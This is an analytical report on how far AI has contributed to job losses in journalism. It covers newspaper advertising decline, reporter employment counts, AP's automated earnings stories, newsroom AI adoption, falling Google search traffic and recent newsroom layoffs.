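About 94 per cent of the job losses since 1990 had occurred by 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in November of that year. Since then, jobs have declined at almost the same rate as in the previous ten years. AI could still have contributed, because the decline might otherwise have slowed, but there is no change in the trend that would suggest it did.

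Newspapers cut newsroom jobs mainly because they lost advertising income, not because reporters' tasks had been automated. Shops, employers, estate agents and people selling used cars had bought advertising space, and this income paid for much of the reporting. Websites such as Craigslist then offered small advertisements for little or nothing, and Google and Facebook let shops aim their advertising at likely customers. Pew Research Center estimates that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to about $10 billion in 2022. Publishers merged, closed titles and ran the same stories in several papers.

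Most of the people who lost newspaper jobs were probably not journalists. BLS (2024) counted 98,960 employees at newspaper publishers in May 2023, of whom 15,250 were reporters and 14,670 were editors. The others included advertising sales agents, press operators, mail clerks and drivers.

#### Counting reporters

Official counts of reporters differ on whether the number has fallen. BuzzStream's *How Many Journalists Are There in the US?* (2026) compares a count from employers, which covers only people on a payroll, with one from households, which includes freelancers.

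| Year | Reporters on payrolls | Journalists, including freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 64,590 | |
| 2018 | 43,030 | 73,329 |
| 2021 | 39,080 | 87,515 |
| 2024 | 41,550 | 87,160 |
| 2025 | 39,250 | |

The payroll count fell by 39 per cent between 1999 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its method in 2021 and its industry classification in 2022, which makes the small movements since then hard to interpret. The household count rose until 2021 and has been flat since, with a margin of error of about 6,000.

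Freelancers seem to explain only a small part of the gap between the two counts, although BuzzStream attributes the gap to them. In 2024 the gap was about 45,600. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook, 16 per cent of the 49,300 reporters that year were self-employed, or about 7,900 people. Much of the rest may come from people who call themselves journalists but whose employers classify them as something else.

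The handbook's 2025 edition projected a loss of 1,900 reporters' jobs, or 4 per cent, by 2034. It attributed the loss to falling advertising revenue and mergers and did not mention AI. The payroll count fell by 2,300 in the year to May 2025 alone. The two figures come from different series, and the bureau warns against reading much into one year's change in the payroll survey, so the drop does not prove the projection wrong. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), the next set of forecasts, added that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in the arts and media, but it still assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace.

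#### Publishing and online media

Between 2000 and 2024, employment fell by 78.6 per cent at newspaper publishers and by 61.3 per cent at magazine and other periodical publishers, while total private employment grew by 20.5 per cent, according to BLS's *Industries with employment decreases from 2000 to 2024* (2025). Figures for publishing as a whole can hide this decline because they include software companies. BLS counted about 900,000 jobs in that broader industry in May 2026. In 1990, publishers of newspapers, periodicals, books and directories had 842,300 jobs, according to FRED (2026).

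Some work moved online. From June 1990 to March 2016, newspapers lost about 275,000 jobs and internet publishing and broadcasting gained about 168,000, according to official figures in infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing & Other Media* (2016). Together, the two industries lost about 107,000 jobs. Many of the online jobs were not in journalism, however, since that category also covers search sites and streaming services. Pew Research Center's *U.S. newsroom employment has fallen 26% since 2008* (2021) counted only reporters, editors, photographers and videographers in newspapers, broadcasting and online news. About 24,000 of these jobs disappeared between 2008 and 2014, before there were generative AI products.

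### Software that does newsroom work

AI can reduce newsroom employment in two ways. It can take over some of a newsroom's tasks, as cash machines took over some of bank tellers' work. It can also keep readers from visiting news sites by answering their questions, much as mobile banking kept customers away from branches.

#### The Associated Press's earnings stories

In July 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began automating its short stories on companies' quarterly profits. Its reporters had been writing about 300 of these a quarter. Software from Automated Insights turned figures from Zacks Investment Research into stories of 150 to 300 words. In AP's announcement, *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Colford said the aim was to produce up to 4,400 stories a quarter.

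Journalists checked every automated story at first, but from October 2014 the stories went straight to AP's customers. Output passed 3,000 stories a quarter by early 2015 and 4,000 by late 2015. White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* quotes an AP editor who said the automated reports had far fewer errors than the manual ones. Reporters had not enjoyed writing the stories themselves, and one compared it to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis", according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*.

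AP said at the outset that it was not eliminating jobs, and Poynter (2015) reported in January that AP had cut none because of the software. These assurances come from AP and the software's supplier, in which AP had invested, not from independent staffing records.

The AP editor estimated that automation had freed about 20 per cent of the time that staff spent on earnings reports, while *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* gives a fifth of all staff time. The editor's version fits the other evidence better. Automated Insights put the saving at the equivalent of three full-time employees, according to Emerj's *News Organization Leverages AI to Generate Automated Narratives from Big Data*. If that was a fifth of the time spent on earnings reports, the reports had taken up the equivalent of 15 full-time staff. The "several dozen reporters" who Poynter (2014) said would be affected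 could easily have shared that much work. If it was a fifth of all staff time, the whole business staff would have been the equivalent of only 15 full-time employees, which is too few given the number of reporters affected.

Most of the companies AP covered in late 2015 (57 per cent) had received no AP coverage before automation, according to a study described in Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016). The study also found that trading in the shares of newly covered companies rose, so investors were using the stories. If three people had written the original 300 stories, 4,000 would have taken 40 people at the same pace. Counting those 40 jobs as lost to the software would be misleading, because AP had never had them and showed no sign of planning to create them.

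The growth in output did not protect the existing jobs either. When cloth became cheaper, factories needed more weavers to make the extra cloth, but AP's extra stories needed almost no labour. The reporters kept their jobs because AP had other work for them, such as investigations and stories about what the figures meant. A publisher short of money could have saved the same amount of labour and dismissed three people.

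#### Newsrooms since ChatGPT

AP's software could only fill templates with well-organised data. Language models can also work from interviews, press releases and government documents, so they can do many more newsroom tasks. RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,899 journalists in 19 countries and territories by Cision, a company that sells public relations software. The share who used no AI tools fell from 33 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in early 2026. Of the journalists surveyed, 48 per cent used AI for ideas, interview questions and headlines, 43 per cent for research and fact-checking, and 41 per cent for transcribing or summarising.

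Chatbots seem to save journalists little time, or did until recently. Danish journalists who used them in late 2024 reported saving 2.5 per cent of their working hours. In a newsroom of 40 such users, that equals one full-time job, but each person saves only about an hour a week, so an editor could not cut a post without reorganising everyone else's work.

Some tools save much more time on a single task. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) describes FactGenie, which picks out key facts from press releases for 150 journalists at the Reuters news agency. FactGenie has halved the average time they take to send alerts about news other than company announcements. After the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated, The New York Times used AI to transcribe and search thousands of his podcasts and videos. It finished the investigation in two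 weeks, while similar ones had previously taken a year or more. Both tools speed up one stage of reporting, and a journalist still checks the result.

Other publishers use AI to produce more stories with few people. Newsquest, a British regional publisher, has more than 30 "AI-assisted reporters", who check and add to stories drafted by a tool that can produce up to 30 a day. Velora Cycling, a specialist news site, has a staff of one, a former magazine editor who supervises AI as it drafts articles, chooses pictures and writes social media posts. These are new jobs, and small sites like Velora might not exist without AI. Such sites may also take readers from larger newsrooms, much as French firms with robots took customers from their rivals.

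The Reuters Institute surveyed 280 editors, chief executives and other digital leaders in 51 countries and territories. Of these, 67 per cent said AI had not reduced staff numbers, 16 per cent reported a small reduction, and 9 per cent said it had added roles or costs. Forty-four per cent called the results of their AI projects promising, 42 per cent called them limited, and 13 per cent called them transformational.

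These figures are shares of organisations, so they do not measure the net change in jobs. If the organisations that cut staff were much larger than those that added roles, the losses would be greater than the percentages suggest. The institute selected respondents for their positions rather than at random, and executives may have been reluctant to admit cuts. Even so, managers who see AI as a way to save money would have had little reason to hide large savings, and very few reported any.

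Staff cuts can also lead to AI use. In the Cision survey, 49 per cent of journalists named shrinking budgets, staff cuts and heavier workloads as a main challenge, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. A reporter who takes over a laid-off colleague's work has good reason to use software to transcribe interviews. A study comparing newsrooms with and without AI could therefore find more layoffs where AI use was high, even though the layoffs came first.

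### Fewer visits from search

Many news sites earn money from advertising, and a large share of their visitors arrive through Google. In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above some of its search results. Readers who find their answer in the summary may not open the article it came from. By late 2025 these summaries appeared on about 10 per cent of American results pages, according to the Reuters Institute.

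The institute obtained figures from Chartbeat, whose software measures visits to news sites. Between November 2024 and November 2025, visits from Google's ordinary search results fell by 33 per cent across 2,576 sites worldwide, and by 38 per cent at the 797 American sites among them. The institute says it is unclear how much of this decline AI Overviews caused.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. Search visits had fallen by 21 per cent since May 2023, according to *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026). If both figures describe the same sites, visits in November 2024 must have been about 18 per cent higher than in May 2023 (0.79 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.18), so the 33 per cent fall is partly a return from a peak. The US presidential election that November probably sent unusually many people to news sites.

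Other evidence also shows declines, though their size varies. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a median fall of 10 per cent in Google search visits over eight weeks in mid-2025 among members of Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association. A median describes the middle publisher, while Chartbeat's total depends heavily on the largest sites, so the two can differ even if both are correct. In one extreme case, the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90 per cent of its traffic.

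Google disputes that its summaries are reducing traffic to websites. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites had been roughly stable over the previous year, and that reports of sharp falls relied on faulty methods or isolated examples. Google did not publish the underlying data. The total covered all websites, so news sites could have lost visits while forums and video sites gained them.

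Zhao and Berman found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) that visits from search to 30 large newspaper sites held steady until May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, and then declined. Google also changed its ranking system that August, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the decline each change caused. Google's summaries have largely left out hard news, possibly because of the risk of errors, so publishers of weather forecasts, television listings and horoscopes are more likely to have lost visits.

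#### What a lost visit costs

A rough formula connects search visits to a publisher's income:

revenue lost = advertising revenue × share of visits from search × fall in search visits.

Suppose two publishers each have £10 million in revenue and 100 staff who cost £60,000 each. The first earns £6 million from advertising on its website and gets half its visits from Google. A 33 per cent fall in those visits costs it £990,000, the cost of 16 or 17 staff. The second relies mainly on subscriptions, earns £1 million from advertising and gets a fifth of its visits from Google. The same fall costs it £66,000, the cost of about one employee, although it may later find it harder to attract new subscribers.

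The first publisher might cut 16 jobs without using any AI itself. A reporter's exposure score covers only tasks, so it would not reflect this risk. The cuts may also fall on departments whose work AI does badly, such as photography or local reporting, if managers choose to save money there.

Chatbots send news sites few readers to replace those they have lost. Google search alone brings the sites 500 times as many visits as ChatGPT, according to Chartbeat. Some publishers sell AI companies the right to use their articles, but only 20 per cent of the executives the Reuters Institute surveyed expected substantial income from such deals, and another 20 per cent expected none.

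About three-quarters of the large publishers that Zhao and Berman studied tried to stop AI companies from copying their articles, using a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Over the next six weeks, their weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent compared with sites that had not yet done so, possibly because chatbots mentioned them less often. Blocking did not bring readers back, but it may do little lasting harm, since the estimated loss becomes statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks and smaller publishers showed no clear loss.

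#### New roles

Publishers told the Reuters Institute that they would put more effort into on-the-ground reporting, analysis and video, and less into general news, travel guides and product reviews, which chatbots can easily summarise. In 2025 the Daily Mail's owner had a new unit of about 60 young creators, designers and video editors producing material for social media. Competition from influencers was a large part of the reason for the unit, so these jobs cannot be attributed entirely to AI.

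The new jobs also require different skills from the ones that are disappearing. A publisher may not hire a television listings writer to present short videos. As with telephone operators, newcomers may do better than existing workers, but nobody has yet followed individual journalists to find out.

### Newsroom cuts in 2025 and 2026

Job cuts across American radio, television, newspapers and digital media rose 18 per cent in 2025, according to RBR. This figure does not subtract new hires, and employers' stated reasons for the best-known cuts varied considerably.

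Business Insider, an American news site, cut about 21 per cent of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, gave lost traffic as the reason, telling staff that the company had to be small enough to withstand sharp falls that it could not control. The company also closed most of its shopping coverage, which relied on search. In the same message, Peng encouraged everyone to use AI at work and said that most staff already did. The company hoped that AI would make the remaining staff more productive.

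The Washington Post cut about a third of its staff in February 2026, including more than 300 journalists. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, said that the paper had lost money for too long and that its search traffic had fallen by nearly half in three years. AI was at most one cause among several. The Post had also lost many subscribers after its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing a candidate in the 2024 presidential election.

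The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's owner announced in January 2026 that it would close the paper, citing more than $350 million in losses over 20 years. Most of those losses came before ChatGPT's release. According to reportearth, the Post-Gazette and Washington Post decisions may together eliminate 500 or more jobs, none of which appear in the 2025 employment figures.

Reach, which publishes the Daily Mirror and many local papers in Britain, cut 220 jobs and created 60, a net loss of 160. The net loss would be the same whether the 60 new jobs went to dismissed staff or to people from outside.

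None of these employers offered evidence that software had taken over the dismissed journalists' tasks. Their explanations somewhat support the view that lost traffic is causing job losses, but a manager may find it easier to blame Google than a failed strategy. A more convincing test would compare publishers that relied heavily on search before May 2024 with similar publishers that did not.

### Studies of journalists and freelance writers

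Of the existing research, Zhao and Berman's study comes closest to measuring AI's effect on newsroom hiring. They matched the 30 newspaper sites to job advertisements and looked for a drop in editorial jobs after ChatGPT's release. They found no sudden drop, and editorial jobs became a larger share of the newspapers' job advertisements.

A rising editorial share of job advertisements does not guarantee more editorial jobs. If a newspaper cuts its total job advertisements from 100 to 50 and its editorial ones from 30 to 20, the editorial share rises from 30 to 40 per cent while editorial hiring falls by a third. The study found no sudden fall in editorial advertisements, which is some reassurance. But advertisements do not record dismissals, and the study's main period ends in May 2024, just as Google introduced its summaries. The 30 sites are also large, while many of the papers that have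 closed were small and local.

The evidence of harm is clearer for freelance writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* summarises research by Demirci and colleagues, which found that advertisements for writing work on one large platform fell by about 30 per cent relative to manual work after ChatGPT's release. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) puts the fall across the writing and coding jobs most open to automation at 21 per cent within eight months. Another study in the review found a much smaller effect on writers, who got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less.

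Part of the difference may come from whether the researchers counted total jobs or jobs per writer. Suppose 100 writers share 1,000 jobs a month, or 10 each. If the number of jobs falls to 700 and 28 writers leave the platform, the remaining 72 have about 9.7 each, a fall of only 3 per cent. Research on writing and translation found that the number of active freelancers shrank, but by less than demand for their work.

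The decline has continued. On Upwork, another freelance platform, job ads for content writing fell more than twice as fast as job ads overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026). People use ChatGPT heavily for the same kind of writing, which suggests that clients now use it to produce drafts they would once have paid for.

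Content writing is mostly blog posts, product descriptions and marketing copy. It requires little of the interviewing, observation and legal responsibility involved in reporting, so these results apply more to someone who rewrites press releases than to a journalist who covers the courts. They could still matter to journalists who rely on commercial writing for extra income.

No study has yet established how many journalists' jobs AI has eliminated or created. Nor has any separated the jobs lost because AI did newsroom tasks from those lost because AI answers kept readers away from news sites. Researchers would need staff records from many publishers, including those that closed, and data on each publisher's use of AI and its reliance on search before 2024. Most publishers keep those records private.
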